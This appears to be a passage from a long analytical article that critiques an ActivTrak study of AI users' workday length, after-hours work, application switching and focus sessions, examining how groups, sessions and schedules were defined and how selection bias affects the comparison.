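Office workers who use Gemini in Google Docs or Copilot in Word probably work hours similar to those of other AI users, so missing them would tend to shrink the gap. Missing people who use AI mainly on their phones could widen it. ActivTrak has not published an estimate of how many users of either kind were missed in the sample, but it may soon be able to make one for some customers. When it announced embedded detection, ActivTrak suggested that customers compare the percentage of AI users in the standalone and embedded views.

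## How workers were sorted by intensity of AI use

After measuring each worker's time in AI tools, the lab sorted the 9,140 workers into four groups. Tech Times UK gives these limits:

| Group | Time in AI tools per day | Sessions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users | Apparently none | Apparently none |
| Light users | Less than 10 minutes | No condition stated |
| Regular users | 10 to 45 minutes | No condition stated |
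| Heavy users | More than 45 minutes | At least five |

Neither Gil nor Tech Times UK explains what counts as a session, how the lab averaged the minutes, or who counts as a non-user. A non-user is presumably someone with no recorded AI time between 1 April and 25 September. That would be a strict test, because a single ten-minute visit to ChatGPT during those 128 weekdays would make someone a light user with an average of about five seconds a day. The lab may have set a minimum to avoid this.

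The length of the period also affects how many people remain non-users, because the longer people are tracked, the more of them may try AI at least once. This may partly explain why ActivTrak's annual report put the share of employees who use AI at 80% in 2025, while its chief executive, Heidi Farris, gave a figure of 43% in Fortune for the lab's mid-2026 analysis. The samples also differ, and the rules for counting users may too.

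### How many workers were in each group

The coverage doesn't give group sizes, but other data from the same lab suggest that few workers were heavy users. In the mid-2026 analysis, Altemus put 2,369 of 120,620 people (2%) in the category for the most intensive AI use. If the October sample had the same mix, about 180 of its 9,140 workers would be in that category and about 5,200 would be non-users. These estimates are rough because the categories don't match the study's groups and knowledge workers probably use AI more than other staff.

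The annual report's data also suggest that most AI users would be light users in the October study, since they spend less than 1% of their hours in AI tools. *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption* (Altemus, 2026) reports that only 3% spend between 7% and 10%. The threshold for heavy use, 45 minutes, is about 9% of an eight-hour day.

The lab may have picked its sample to include more heavy users than this. If it didn't, the heavy users' averages may be based on only a couple of hundred people, and a few software companies with unusual hours could noticeably change those averages.

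### Averages and sessions

The daily averages in ActivTrak's product glossary seem to include days without any AI use, which affects how occasional users are classified. A consultant who spends an hour with a chatbot every Tuesday and Thursday averages 24 minutes a day over a five-day week, making her a regular user. If the lab counted only the days she used AI, her average would be 60 minutes, above the limit for regular use.

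The lab could also have classified each day separately, making the consultant a non-user on Monday and perhaps a heavy user on Tuesday. The study would then have partly compared the same people's quiet days with their busy ones.

ActivTrak counts the average number of times a day that someone "initiates a new AI session", but does not define what ends a session. In the glossary's example, a woman opens Copilot in the morning, after lunch and later in the afternoon, which makes three sessions. It is unclear how many sessions ActivTrak would count if she had also switched between Copilot and her report all morning.

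In another example from the same glossary, someone who switches between AI tools and other applications more than five times a day meets a requirement of more than five sessions. If each switch starts a session, a worker who copies six paragraphs from a chatbot into a document, one at a time, could have six sessions in half an hour. She would have only one if a new session required a 30-minute break. "At least five sessions" could therefore describe someone who uses AI throughout the day or someone who uses it heavily for a single half-hour. The threshold may also make some application switching part of the definition of a heavy user.

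### People who fit none of the groups

The published limits don't cover someone who uses AI for 60 minutes a day in two sessions, which is too many minutes for a regular user but too few sessions for a heavy one. The lab may have counted such people as regular users, excluded them, or used a fuller definition than the one reported in the press.

People who use AI every day in just one or two long sessions may not be rare. ActivTrak describes such people to its customers as "deeply engaged but focused". A lawyer who spends an hour questioning a chatbot about one contract would fit this description, and so might a programmer who works for hours at a time in the code editor Cursor, if the lab counted it as an AI tool. If the lab left these people out, its heavy users would be mainly people who often switch between AI and other tools, and that alone would probably make the group's focus sessions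 shorter.

### People who changed group

The study covers almost six months, long enough for many workers to change their habits. Someone who didn't use AI for the first 64 weekdays and then used it for an hour a day for the other 64 would average 30 minutes a day. The lab would call her a regular user, although she never used AI at that level.

Changes like this seem to be common among the people who use AI most. In the mid-2026 analysis, Altemus found that about 70% of people in the most intensive category stayed there from one quarter to the next. That category grew from 1,739 people in the first quarter of 2026 to 2,369 in the second. If 70% of the first-quarter members stayed, about 1,220 people remained, and nearly half of the second-quarter members were new.

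Roughly three in ten workers left the top category each quarter, which is hard to reconcile with Farris's statement in Fortune that "almost no one who goes deep ever comes back". However, many of them may have moved down only one level.

Other companies state how they handle changing habits. GitHub's *New Copilot usage metrics impact dashboard* (2026) groups programmers by how they used Copilot, the company's AI coding assistant, over a rolling 28-day window. Under such a rule, someone who took up AI in July would be a non-user in June and a user in August. The October study may have used a similar rule, so that one worker could contribute to several groups, or it may have given each worker a single label for the whole period.

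### Why longer days produce more AI minutes

Sorting people by minutes of AI use links heavier use to longer workdays, even if neither affects the other. If two people each spend 8.5% of their day in AI tools, the one with an eight-hour day logs 41 minutes and counts as a regular user, while the one with a 9.5-hour day logs 48 minutes and can count as a heavy user.

A longer workday also makes it easier to meet the five-session requirement. Someone who opens a chatbot every 1 hour 50 minutes averages 4.4 sessions in an eight-hour day and 5.2 in a 9.5-hour day, so they would meet the requirement only with the longer day.

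The table shows the effect in an invented workforce of 2,000 people. Half work eight-hour days and half work 9.5-hour days, and AI use takes up the same shares of the day in both halves. Everyone who uses AI for more than 45 minutes has at least five sessions.

| Share of day in AI tools | People in each half | 8-hour day | 9.5-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 minutes, light | 6 minutes, light |
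| 5% | 300 | 24 minutes, regular | 29 minutes, regular |
| 8.5% | 150 | 41 minutes, regular | 48 minutes, heavy |
| 15% | 50 | 72 minutes, heavy | 86 minutes, heavy |

The heavy group contains 50 people with short days and 200 with long ones, so its average workday is

(50 × 8 + 200 × 9.5) ÷ 250 = 9.2 hours.

Light users average 8.75 hours, the same as the whole workforce, and regular users average 8.6. Heavy users appear to work 27 minutes longer than light users, although AI has no effect on anyone's hours. If the lab instead sorted these people by the share of their time spent using AI, every group would contain equal numbers of short and long days and average 8.75 hours.

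This example exaggerates the effect by placing 300 people close to the 45-minute limit. For a more cautious estimate, suppose that the chance of being a heavy user rises only in proportion to the length of the day. The average workday of heavy users is then

overall average + variance ÷ overall average.

With an overall average of 8.4 hours and a standard deviation of 1.5 hours, that is 8.4 + 2.25 ÷ 8.4, or about 8.7 hours, so the method of sorting would add 16 minutes. The true effect could be larger. To pass 45 minutes in AI tools, a worker must spend more than 9.4% of an eight-hour day in them, but only 7.9% of a 9.5-hour day. Few people use AI tools that much, so many more may reach the lower figure.

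### Which group had the longest workday

The published figures suggest that workdays don't get longer from light to regular to heavy users, though they would if this link were the main influence on the averages. Gil and Tech Times UK give a range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours for AI users but don't say which group is at which end.

The after-hours figures offer a clue. Tech Times UK reports that heavy users did 18 minutes more after-hours work than non-users, and that this work made up 32.3% of heavy users' workday and 31.9% of non-users'. If these are shares of the workday span, the heavy users' average span can be worked out:

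- Non-users' after-hours work: 31.9% of 7.6 hours = about 145 minutes
- Heavy users' after-hours work: 145 + 18 = about 163 minutes
- Heavy users' workday span: 163 ÷ 0.323 = about 506 minutes, or 8.4 hours

If heavy users had averaged 9.1 hours, the difference in after-hours work would have been about 31 minutes instead of 18. Heavy users were therefore probably at the bottom of the range, 48 minutes above non-users, which would mean the 90-minute gap in the headline is between non-users and either light or regular users.

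That would weaken the idea that people work longer the more they use AI. It would also mean that the 45-minute limit did not create the headline gap, because that limit's link with day length makes heavy users' days look longer. A similar link at the 10-minute limit could still have raised the average for regular users.

### The maturity stages

ActivTrak uses a different method in AI Insights, which assigns each person to one of four "AI Adoption Maturity" stages. According to ActivTrak's documentation for customers who analyse the data in their own reporting tools, the stages are based on how many workdays include AI use, what share of productive time goes to AI, and how many AI sessions the person has per day.

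| Stage | Workdays with AI use | Share of productive time | Average sessions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No usage | None | 0% | 0 |
| 1: Research assistance | Fewer than half | Any | Any |
| | At least half, but not all | Up to 10% | Any |
| 2: Task execution | At least half, but not all | Over 10% and up to 20% | Any |
| | At least half, but not all | Over 20% | Up to 5 |
| | All | Up to 10% | Any |
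| | All | Over 10% | Up to 5 |
| 3: Workflow integration | At least half, but not all | Over 20% | Over 5 |
| | All | Over 10% | Over 5 |

In its main guide to AI Insights, ActivTrak has since added a fourth signal, whether a person uses mainly standalone or embedded AI. This signal moves some people with five sessions or fewer from Stage 2 to Stage 3 because most of their AI use is embedded. The new rules also have a gap, probably because of a misprint. They don't cover someone who uses mainly embedded AI every workday, for more than 10% of productive time, in fewer than five sessions.

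The stages and the study's groups can rank the same people very differently. The table below applies the three-signal rules to five invented workers, each with seven hours of productive time a day. It assumes the lab averaged minutes and sessions over all workdays.

| AI use | Study's group | Maturity stage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes in two sessions, every workday | Light | 2 |
| 6 minutes in two sessions, nine workdays in ten | Light | 1 |
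| 60 minutes in two sessions, every workday | None | 2 |
| 50 minutes in five sessions, every workday | Heavy | 2 |
| 125 minutes in 13 sessions, two workdays in five | Heavy | 1 |

A light user can be at Stage 2 while a heavy user is at Stage 1, because the stages depend so much on regularity. Under the rule for daily use, someone who uses AI for six minutes every workday drops from Stage 2 to Stage 1 by missing a single day, and nearly everyone will miss one over six months.

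### Grouping by share of work hours

For its March 2026 report, the lab grouped AI users by the share of their total work hours they spent in AI tools. The published bands include one below 1% and one from 7% to 10%, the latter of which ActivTrak linked to the highest productivity. This method avoids the problem with grouping by minutes, because two people who each spend 8.5% of their hours in AI tools are in the same band however long they work.

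Sorting by share can create the opposite problem, though. Some people use AI for a fixed task, such as drafting a daily report, which takes the same time however long they work. If two people each spend 40 minutes on such a task, the share is 11% for the one who works six hours and 7% for the one who works 9.5 hours, so the person with the shorter day is placed in the higher group. Sorting by share removes the link with day length only if AI time grows in proportion to the day.

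The maturity stages also use a share of time, so they could have the same bias. This may partly explain why Altemus found shorter workdays at Stage 3 than at Stage 2.

Farris argued in Fortune in August that using more AI is not the same as using it maturely, and criticised models that measure "how much, not how well". About ten weeks later, her company's lab published a study that sorted people by how much AI they used. Minutes are a reasonable choice for a study of time and are easier to understand than the stages. But the lab could have reported the average workday using both minutes and shares. If the pattern were similar, the choice of method would matter much less.

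Dividing AI users into three groups does not explain why the reported gap between users and non-users is so much larger than the 8 minutes in ActivTrak's 2025 report. If the range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours covers all three groups, the average for all users must also fall within it, whatever the groups' sizes, so comparing all users with non-users would still give a gap of at least 48 minutes. The rule for who counts as a non-user may explain part of the increase.

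## How workday length and after-hours work were calculated

The average workday spans of AI users and non-users differ by 48 to 90 minutes, which is 11% to 20% of a non-user's 7.6-hour day. Because the averages are rounded to a tenth of an hour, the widest gap could be anywhere from 84 to 96 minutes.

### From first activity to last

In its glossary for AI Insights, ActivTrak defines workday span as the average time between a person's first and last recorded activity in a working day. Someone whose first activity is at 9:00 a.m. and last is at 5:15 p.m. has a span of 8.25 hours that day. AI Insights also compares the spans of AI users and non-users, much as the study did, so the lab probably used this definition or a similar one.

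Workday length is all the time between the first and last activity, including breaks for lunch or a dentist appointment. The hypothetical days below show how much this span can differ from the time spent working.

| Day | Activity on the computer | Span | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 9:00–17:00, with a 30-minute lunch | 8 h | 7 h 30 min |
| Long break | 8:00–12:00 and 15:00–18:00 | 10 h | 7 h |
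| Late email | Ordinary day, plus an email at 21:25–21:30 | 12 h 30 min | 7 h 35 min |
| Half day | 9:00–13:00 | 4 h | 4 h |
| Saturday | Five minutes at 10:00 and five at 16:00 | 6 h 5 min | 10 min |

The person with the long break works half an hour less than the person with the ordinary day, but her span is two hours longer. A late email lengthens the span even more on the day it is sent. If someone who normally finishes at 5 p.m. sends a late email every third workday, as in the table, her average span rises by 90 minutes. This equals the headline gap, though she works less than two extra minutes a day on average.

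Subtracting ActivTrak's own break figures from the span would help but not fully correct it. ActivTrak caps recorded breaks at two hours, so the four and a half hours before a late email would count as a two-hour break.

Short days lower the average. If 90% of non-users worked eight-hour days and the other 10% worked four-hour days, non-users would average 7.6 hours, as they did in the study. If all AI users worked eight-hour days, part-time work among non-users would account for 24 minutes of the gap between the two groups.

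ActivTrak warns customers that weekend activity can also lower daily averages, because a quick look at email on a Saturday can count as an active day. Someone with five eight-hour days and one five-minute Saturday would average 6 hours 41 minutes over the six days. Employers can change which days count, but it is unclear which days the lab included.

The span still has some use as a measure, because people who start earlier and finish later often do work more, and a long span can be a burden even with a long break in the middle. But a 90-minute difference in span does not necessarily mean 90 minutes of extra work.

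### Long days for AI users or short days for non-users

ActivTrak's annual reports suggest that non-users may be the unusual group in the October study. The average workday ran from about 8 a.m. to 4:39 p.m., or 8 hours 39 minutes, in the 2025 report and spanned 8 hours 44 minutes in the 2026 report. Both averages fall within the October range for AI users and are more than an hour longer than the non-users' 7.6 hours.

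The comparison is rough because the annual averages include both AI users and non-users, and the samples differ. Still, AI users in the October study seem to have had fairly normal workdays by ActivTrak's standards. The lab could have described the same result as non-users having workdays up to 90 minutes shorter than AI users. Readers would then have asked who the non-users were and whether they worked part-time or spent much of the day away from a computer.

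### Eighteen more minutes after hours

Heavy users did 18 minutes more after-hours work a day than non-users, but the share of the workday it made up was almost the same in both groups (32.3% and 31.9%). If heavy users had an 8.4-hour day, the 0.4-percentage-point difference accounts for about two of those minutes. The other 16 come from heavy users having a longer workday, with roughly the same share of it after hours. Tech Times UK drew much the same conclusion. Heavy users therefore don't appear to push an unusually large share of their work into the evening.

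The published figures don't measure billing, although Wilkins described the 18 minutes as "extra billable time". It is also unclear whether they are minutes of activity. Suppose someone stops work at 5 p.m. and then spends five minutes on an email at 9:30 p.m. The email would add about four and a half hours to their workday if the lab included after-hours work in the span, but only five minutes if it counted recorded activity.

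### How the software sets scheduled hours

Neither Gil nor Tech Times UK explains how the lab determined each worker's scheduled hours. According to ActivTrak's *Creating Schedules*, every account in the product starts with a default schedule of 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, with a 60-minute break. This schedule applies to everyone the employer has not assigned to a different one.

If the lab relied on these schedules, it may have used many that were wrong. ActivTrak describes schedules as optional for customers who want only basic monitoring, and all staff stay on the nine-to-five default unless their employer changes it. Some plans allow only three schedules, too few for a company with four shifts. The software doesn't support schedules that cross midnight, so people who work overnight can't have a correct one. People on flexible schedules have set days but no start or end times,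 so the lab would have needed another rule for them.

Even so, a share of almost a third is surprisingly high. The average workday in the 2025 report ran from 8:00 a.m. to 4:39 p.m., so only the first hour, or 12% of the span, fell outside a nine-to-five schedule. The share for a whole workforce would be somewhat higher, because some people start much earlier or finish much later than average.

If 31.9% of non-users' 7.6 hours fell outside their schedules, only a little over five hours fell inside, which is strange because the default schedule covers eight. Late emails don't explain this well, since they would also have made the non-users' spans long.

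Weekend work could explain some of the discrepancy, because all of it falls outside a Monday-to-Friday schedule. But to raise the share from 12% to 32% on its own, it would have to make up about 23% of all recorded hours. For someone who works five weekdays of 8 hours 39 minutes, that is nearly 13 hours every weekend.

Schedules that don't match people's real hours seem a more likely cause. If an employee works from noon to 8 p.m. but is still on the default schedule, three of her eight hours (37.5%) count as after-hours work every day, even though she isn't working overtime. The same is true for a colleague who works from 6 a.m. to 2 p.m.

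Time zones can produce the same error. ActivTrak applies work schedules in either the company's time zone or the worker's, depending on the account's settings. In one of its examples, a company's account is set to US Central Time and some of its staff work from 8 to 5 in California, which the account shows as 10 to 7. Under the default schedule, two of those hours would count as after-hours work, compared with one if the account used local time.

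The problem is worse for staff in distant countries, and it can also affect the span. ActivTrak says a normal Friday in India may appear split between Friday and Saturday when the account uses a US time zone. During the American summer, someone in India who works from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. starts at 10:30 the previous evening and finishes at 7:30 a.m. in US Central Time, entirely outside the default schedule. In the middle of the week, each American date would contain the end of one workday and the start of the next, so a span calculated by date could be almost 24 hours.

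ActivTrak offers a setting that avoids this by using each worker's local time. The lab may have used local time throughout, or excluded obviously impossible spans. If it did neither, even a few foreign employees could noticeably change a small group's average.

Mismatched schedules would affect the comparison less if they were equally common in both groups, and the similar shares are consistent with that. But "after-hours" is still a doubtful label for this work, because some of it probably took place during someone's normal workday.

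### Which group had the 9.1-hour day

ActivTrak's headline doesn't specify which group of "AI users" it means, but the after-hours figures suggest that heavy users were at the bottom of the range. The table shows how much more after-hours work heavy users would have done than non-users at different span lengths.

| Heavy users' span | After-hours work at 32.3% | More than non-users |
|---|---|---|
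| 8.4 hours | 163 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 8.5 hours | 165 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 8.8 hours | 171 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 9.1 hours | 176 minutes | 31 minutes |

The reported difference of 18 minutes fits a span of 8.4 or 8.5 hours for heavy users. Even allowing for rounding in the published figures, their span would be no more than about 8.5 hours.

This inference assumes that the shares are percentages of the span. The lab could instead have used another measure in ActivTrak's software, non-scheduled productive hours. ActivTrak defines these in a glossary for its schedule reports as the productive time a person spends outside the work schedule. If the shares are percentages of productive time, the span can't be inferred directly from them, and heavy users could still have had the 9.1-hour day.

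In the lab's mid-2026 analysis, Altemus reported that non-users had 6 hours 17 minutes of productive time a day. If the October non-users had the same amount, 31.9% of it would be 120 minutes. Heavy users' 138 minutes would be 32.3% of about 7 hours 8 minutes, so they would have had 51 more minutes of productive time a day than non-users. That difference would be better evidence of extra work than any difference in span, and it would be three times the 17-minute advantage that Altemus found for AI users as a whole.

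The figures are still more likely to be proportions of the span than of something else. Tech Times UK describes them as proportions of the "workday", and calculating them from the span makes heavy users' day about 50 minutes longer than non-users'. That is close to the 48-minute gap at the bottom of the published range, which would be a coincidence if the figures had another base.

The lab could also have calculated each person's after-hours share and then averaged the shares, which gives a slightly different result from dividing the group's average after-hours minutes by its average span. This is unlikely to make a 9.1-hour day for heavy users fit the other figures. If the shares within each group have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and the spans one of 1.5 hours, the correlation between share and span would have to be almost 1 point higher among non-users than among heavy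 users (for example, almost 1 versus about zero). There is no obvious reason for such a large difference.

The wording of the published results also suggests, though only weakly, that heavy AI users did not have the longest workdays. ActivTrak singled them out when it reported after-hours work, application switching and focus, and it would probably have named them in the headline if their workdays had also been the longest.

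### Whether the gap grows with AI use

If heavy users did have an 8.4-hour day, the longest workdays belong to either light or regular users. The published range doesn't show which.

If workdays were longest among light users, that would be especially hard to explain by time spent with AI. Light users spend less than ten minutes a day in AI tools, yet their workdays would be 90 minutes longer than non-users'. Most AI users are probably light users, so most would be in the group with the widest gap. If workdays were longest among regular users, that would be easier to explain as an effect of AI. For example, people might take on extra tasks at first and later become quick enough to finish sooner.

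The lab had seen a similar decline before. Altemus reported average spans of 7 hours 5 minutes for people at Stage 2 of ActivTrak's maturity scale and 6 hours 46 minutes for those at Stage 3, who use AI most intensively. She concluded that "deep integration drives shorter workdays", but a comparison of different people can't establish that AI use caused the difference. Her conclusion is also nearly the opposite of what ActivTrak told the press in October. The two results may still be compatible, because AI users could have longer days than non-users while the most intensive users have shorter days than other AI users.

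Workday lengths are harder to reconcile. Altemus's Stage 3 users had a span more than an hour and a half shorter than any AI group in the October study, even though the two periods overlap by three months. Her spans also look short for the time between first and last activity. AI users in her analysis averaged 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time, so if Stage 2 users were close to that average, their spans left only about half an hour a day for lunch, breaks and other time the software doesn't class as productive. She may have used "workday span" for a different measure, or her averages may include many short days.

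Farris wrote in Fortune that "healthy utilization" in the same analysis also peaked in the middle, at 75% for Stage 2. It was about five points lower at Stage 3, no different from the rate among people who barely use AI. ActivTrak counts people as healthy if their productive hours are within 20% of their team's daily goal, which is seven hours by default. The measure can fall because people work too much or too little, so it doesn't show whether Stage 3 users had longer days. But it is another reason not to assume that working time moves in the same direction with each step up in AI use.

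## How application switching and focus were compared

The lab also looked at how broken up the workday was. Heavy users switched between applications an average of 1.1 times an hour, compared with 0.95 times for non-users. Tech Times UK reports the difference as 15.2%, but the rounded averages differ by 15.8%, so the lab presumably used unrounded averages.

In a day, this comes to one or two extra switches. Suppose the rates apply to the whole workday span, and heavy users had the 8.4-hour day that the after-hours figures suggest:

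- Heavy users: 1.1 × 8.4 hours = 9.2 switches a day
- Non-users: 0.95 × 7.6 hours = 7.2 switches a day

Almost half of that difference comes from the longer day. If both groups worked eight hours, heavy users would switch only 1.2 times more.

Chance could produce a difference as small as 0.15 switches an hour. If the study had about 180 heavy users, as the lab's mid-2026 data suggest, and individual rates had a standard deviation of one switch an hour, the standard error of the heavy users' average would be 1 ÷ √180, or about 0.07, which is about half the difference.

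### What counts as a switch

One switch an hour is very low for office work. ActivTrak's *The Hidden Costs of Context Switching* cites research from the University of California, Irvine, in which IT staff at a financial services firm spent 11 minutes on each task before moving to another. That is more than five task switches an hour. Many tasks need several windows, so a count of every window change would be higher.

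Heavy users had to have at least five AI sessions a day, which also makes it unlikely that the lab counted every move between applications. Someone who opens ChatGPT five times and returns to their work each time has moved ten times, which is more than the heavy users' average for the whole day. People who use AI embedded in their other software could make fewer moves, but they would also switch applications for other tasks, such as reading email.

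Neither Sugue nor Tech Times UK defines a switch. ActivTrak has a measure called an "attention shift" that could explain the low numbers. Its *Insights Data Glossary* defines a shift as using more than a set number of productive applications or websites within a minute, with a default limit of two. ActivTrak also counts a shift when a worker opens more than four screens, such as different documents, within a minute, or moves from a productive activity to an unproductive one.

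ActivTrak uses the term "attention shift" more loosely in the glossary for its customisable reports, where it means any move from one application or task to another. The glossary gives the example of a team averaging 26 shifts a day, or about three an hour over an 8.5-hour day.

The table shows how much the counts can differ, assuming the employer has classed email, Word and ChatGPT as productive and the shopping site as unproductive.

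| What a worker opens within one minute | Changes of application or site | Attention shifts at the default limits |
|---|---|---|
| Word, ChatGPT, Word, ChatGPT, Word | 4 | 0 |
| Email, ChatGPT, Word | 2 | 1 |
| Five Word documents in a row | 0 | 1 |
| Word, then a shopping site | 1 | 1 |

If the lab used the stricter definition, its "switches" are bursts of rapid switching. Someone who goes back and forth between a chatbot and a report all afternoon might have none. Employers can also change the limits, so the same behaviour could produce different counts at different companies unless the lab applied one rule to all 467.

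Other trackers use different rules. According to *What are shifts?*, RescueTime's time-tracking program checks five-minute blocks for moves between broad categories of activity and ignores moves within a category. Rates from different products therefore can't be compared. The comparison between groups within the October study can still be fair if the lab used the same definition throughout.

### Focus sessions and the missing non-users

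Heavy users' focus sessions averaged 37.8 minutes, which was 10.4 minutes (about 22%) shorter than light users' average of 48.2 minutes. This difference is less likely to be due to chance than the difference in application switching, unless session lengths vary enormously from person to person.

ActivTrak compared AI users with non-users on workday length and switching, but the published comparison for focus is between two groups of AI users. Neither Sugue nor Tech Times UK gives a focus average for non-users. Without that average, readers can't assess Gabriela Mauch's statement that AI use contributes to "shorter focus sessions".

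If non-users also averaged about 38 minutes, heavy AI use would be associated with no loss of focus, and light use with longer sessions. If non-users averaged 55 minutes, sessions would get shorter as AI use rose from group to group. If sessions shortened in proportion to switching, non-users would average about 43.5 minutes (37.8 × 1.152), and heavy users' sessions would be 13% shorter. This is only a rough illustration, since sessions also end for other reasons.

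ActivTrak calculates the average length of a focused session by dividing the total minutes of focused work by the number of sessions. Its documents differ on what ends a session. Its guide to time measurement describes focused time as work in a single application, outside chat and meeting tools. The *Insights Data Glossary* instead excludes collaboration and attention shifts. Under that definition, a session could continue while someone alternates between two programs.

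Maria, the invented financial analyst, spent 75 minutes writing a report and checking figures in a spreadsheet. That is one 75-minute session under the looser rule, but a series of sessions of a few minutes each under the single-application rule. Averages of 38 and 48 minutes would be hard to reach with sessions that short, so the lab probably used something closer to the looser rule.

A shorter average session doesn't necessarily mean less focused work. A light user with three 48-minute sessions has 144 minutes of focused time, while a heavy user with five 38-minute sessions has 190. Adding even one short session can lower the average. If someone with two one-hour sessions adds a six-minute one, their total focused time rises but their average session drops from 60 minutes to 42.

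ActivTrak's software also reports total focused hours per day and focused time as a percentage of screen time. The coverage includes neither measure, though either would have shown whether heavy users did less focused work.

### Less time in formal meetings

Formal meetings took up 3% of heavy users' work time and 5% of non-users'. If these are shares of the workday span, heavy users spent about 15 minutes a day in meetings and non-users about 23. Heavy users' longer workday explains a little of the gap in percentages, because 23 minutes is 5% of a 7.6-hour day but 4.5% of an 8.4-hour one. Because both percentages are rounded, the real difference could be anything from one to three percentage points.

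It is unclear what counts as a "formal" meeting. ActivTrak's 2026 annual report measured a broader category, collaboration time, which includes chat and messaging as well as meetings. Collaboration time came to 52 minutes a day, or 13% of productive time. Heavy AI users may have had fewer meetings but sent more messages, so they didn't necessarily collaborate less.

Average focus sessions had already become 9% shorter across the workforce in the annual report (Fortune, 2026), and ActivTrak suggested that more collaboration and multitasking might have contributed to the decline in focused work. But heavy AI users had fewer meetings, which interrupt focus by definition, so their focus sessions should have been longer, other things being equal. Something else must have shortened their sessions, perhaps chat messages, breaks, the AI tools themselves or the kind of work they do.

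### Embedded and browser-based AI

The lab found the largest differences when it compared ways of accessing AI. People with AI embedded in their main application switched 0.6 times an hour, while people who used it through a browser switched 1.7 to 4.2 times. Sugue also reports figures for two occupations. The last column below compares each rate with the non-users' rate of 0.95.

| Group | Switches per hour | Compared with non-users |
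|---|---|---|
| Users of embedded AI | 0.6 | 37% fewer |
| Software engineers | 0.6 | 37% fewer |
| Heavy users | 1.1 | 15% more |
| Operations managers, on average | 1.1 | About 16% more |
| Operations managers, during heavy coordination | 4.1 | 4.3 times as many |
| Users of browser-based AI | 1.7 to 4.2 | 1.8 to 4.4 times as many |

ActivTrak described the difference as a possible "swivel-chair tax" and said browser-based users switched applications more than four times as often as non-users. That is true only at the top of the range. At the bottom, they switched less than twice as often. The coverage doesn't explain whether the range runs across occupations, intensity groups, busy and quiet periods or something else, so it is hard to say what a typical browser-based user did.

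Part of the difference arises because opening ChatGPT in a browser means switching away from the program you were working in. Someone who does this five times in an 8.4-hour day and returns each time makes ten moves, or 1.2 an hour. If the lab counted every move, these visits alone would raise a rate from 0.6 to 1.8 an hour, just inside the browser-based range. Under the stricter definition the effect is smaller but remains, because a chatbot can be the third application used in a minute that would otherwise have had two.

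Embedded AI can interrupt someone just as much as a separate tool, but this measure doesn't capture that. A writer stops writing whether she questions Gemini in a panel beside her document or ChatGPT in another tab, yet the software records a change of application only when she uses ChatGPT. So the comparison shows, as expected, that people switch applications more when they use separate tools, but not how much the switching disrupts their work.

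Another oddity is that embedded users switched less than people who used no AI. AI inside the main program could have caused this by replacing other switches, for instance if a programmer asks the code editor a question instead of going to a search engine. It seems at least as likely that embedded users already had jobs that involve little switching.

The occupational figures support the second explanation. Software engineers have the same rate as embedded users as a whole, 0.6, as we would expect if most of that group were programmers.

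Operations managers relied more on browser-based tools, yet their average of 1.1 is below the whole range reported for browser-based users. Their average rose to 4.1 in periods of heavy coordination. Sugue gives no indication that the managers changed their AI tools at those times. This increase is far larger than the gap between heavy users and non-users, and the kind of work the managers were doing probably explains most of it.

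The managers spent 75.5% of their active time in core applications, and the engineers spent 78.5%. ActivTrak's customers decide which applications are "core" for each team, so the term can cover one code editor for an engineer and a mixture of email, spreadsheets and planning software for a manager. The similar percentages therefore don't show that the two groups concentrated about equally well.

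A comparison within one occupation would be much more informative. If engineers who used a chatbot in a browser switched three times as often as engineers with AI in their code editor, the type of tool would be much more likely to be the cause. The lab may have enough job titles to make that comparison.

### Whether switching means lost concentration

ActivTrak's article on context switching cites a paper on the American Psychological Association's website, which found that adults who repeatedly switched tasks got less done than those who stayed with one. With each switch, the mind has to choose a new goal and then replace the old task's rules with those of the new one. The article also cites a second Irvine study, in which people who were often interrupted made up the time by working faster. ActivTrak argues that the quality of their work suffers in the long run. If so, interruptions could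 do harm even when a person's output looks normal.

These findings are about tasks, however, and the October study counted applications. When Maria checked a figure in her spreadsheet, she was still working on her report, and she might have done worse work if she had stayed in Word and guessed. Counting applications can also miss changes of task. Someone who spends 40 minutes in one email program answering messages about a dozen unrelated subjects may never change application.

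Less switching is also not always better. *The Hidden Cost of Window Management* (2018) describes earlier research that found productivity follows an inverted U, highest with a moderate amount of multitasking and lower with either more or less. The October figures don't show where 0.95 or 1.1 switches an hour would fall on such a curve.

Session length is probably the better of the two measures, because concentration takes time to build. ActivTrak says in *Focus & Collaboration*, a help page for managers, that people need at least 20 minutes of uninterrupted focus to produce high-quality work. Both groups' averages are well above that, which is reassuring for heavy users. But if the first 20 minutes of every session are a warm-up, a 48.2-minute session leaves 28.2 minutes of full concentration and a 37.8-minute session leaves only 17.8. The loss per session would then be 37% rather than 22%.

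An average also doesn't show how many sessions never reach 20 minutes. The share of sessions longer than 20 minutes would be more useful, and ActivTrak's records should be detailed enough to calculate it.

ActivTrak counts the three minutes after an attention shift as multitasking time, to allow for what it calls "attention residue". If the October figures count attention shifts, two more a day would add at most six minutes of divided attention to a heavy user's 8.4-hour day. Operations managers had 4.1 shifts an hour when they were coordinating, which would add up to about 12 minutes of multitasking time an hour at most.

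## What a difference between the groups can and cannot show

The kind of work people do may explain much of the difference in application switching. It could also explain some or all of the difference in workday span, which was 48 to 90 minutes longer for AI users than for non-users. The lab can't determine how much of that difference AI caused, because it can't tell from its records how long the users' days would have been without AI.

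### The two parts of the gap

Any difference between the average workdays of users and non-users is the sum of two parts:

observed gap = effect of AI on its users + selection bias

The effect of AI is the users' actual average workday length minus the average they would have had over the same months without AI. Selection bias is the users' average without AI minus the non-users' average. It is the part of the gap between the groups that would exist even if AI had no effect.

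The textbook chapter *The Experimental Ideal* has the same equation in symbols. Let D be 1 for someone who uses AI and 0 for someone who doesn't. Let Y₁ be the length of a person's workday with AI, and Y₀ its length without. E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among people with". Then

E[Y₁ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D = 1] + (E[Y₀ | D = 1] − E[Y₀ | D = 0])

The left side is the observed gap. The equation always holds because the right side subtracts and then adds back the users' average without AI, E[Y₀ | D = 1]. This is the one number the lab doesn't have. The table shows what different values of that average would mean for the widest gap in the study, between 9.1 and 7.6 hours.

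| Users' average day without AI | Effect of AI | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 hours | 90 minutes longer | None |
| 8.5 hours | 36 minutes longer | 54 minutes |
| 9.1 hours | None | 90 minutes |
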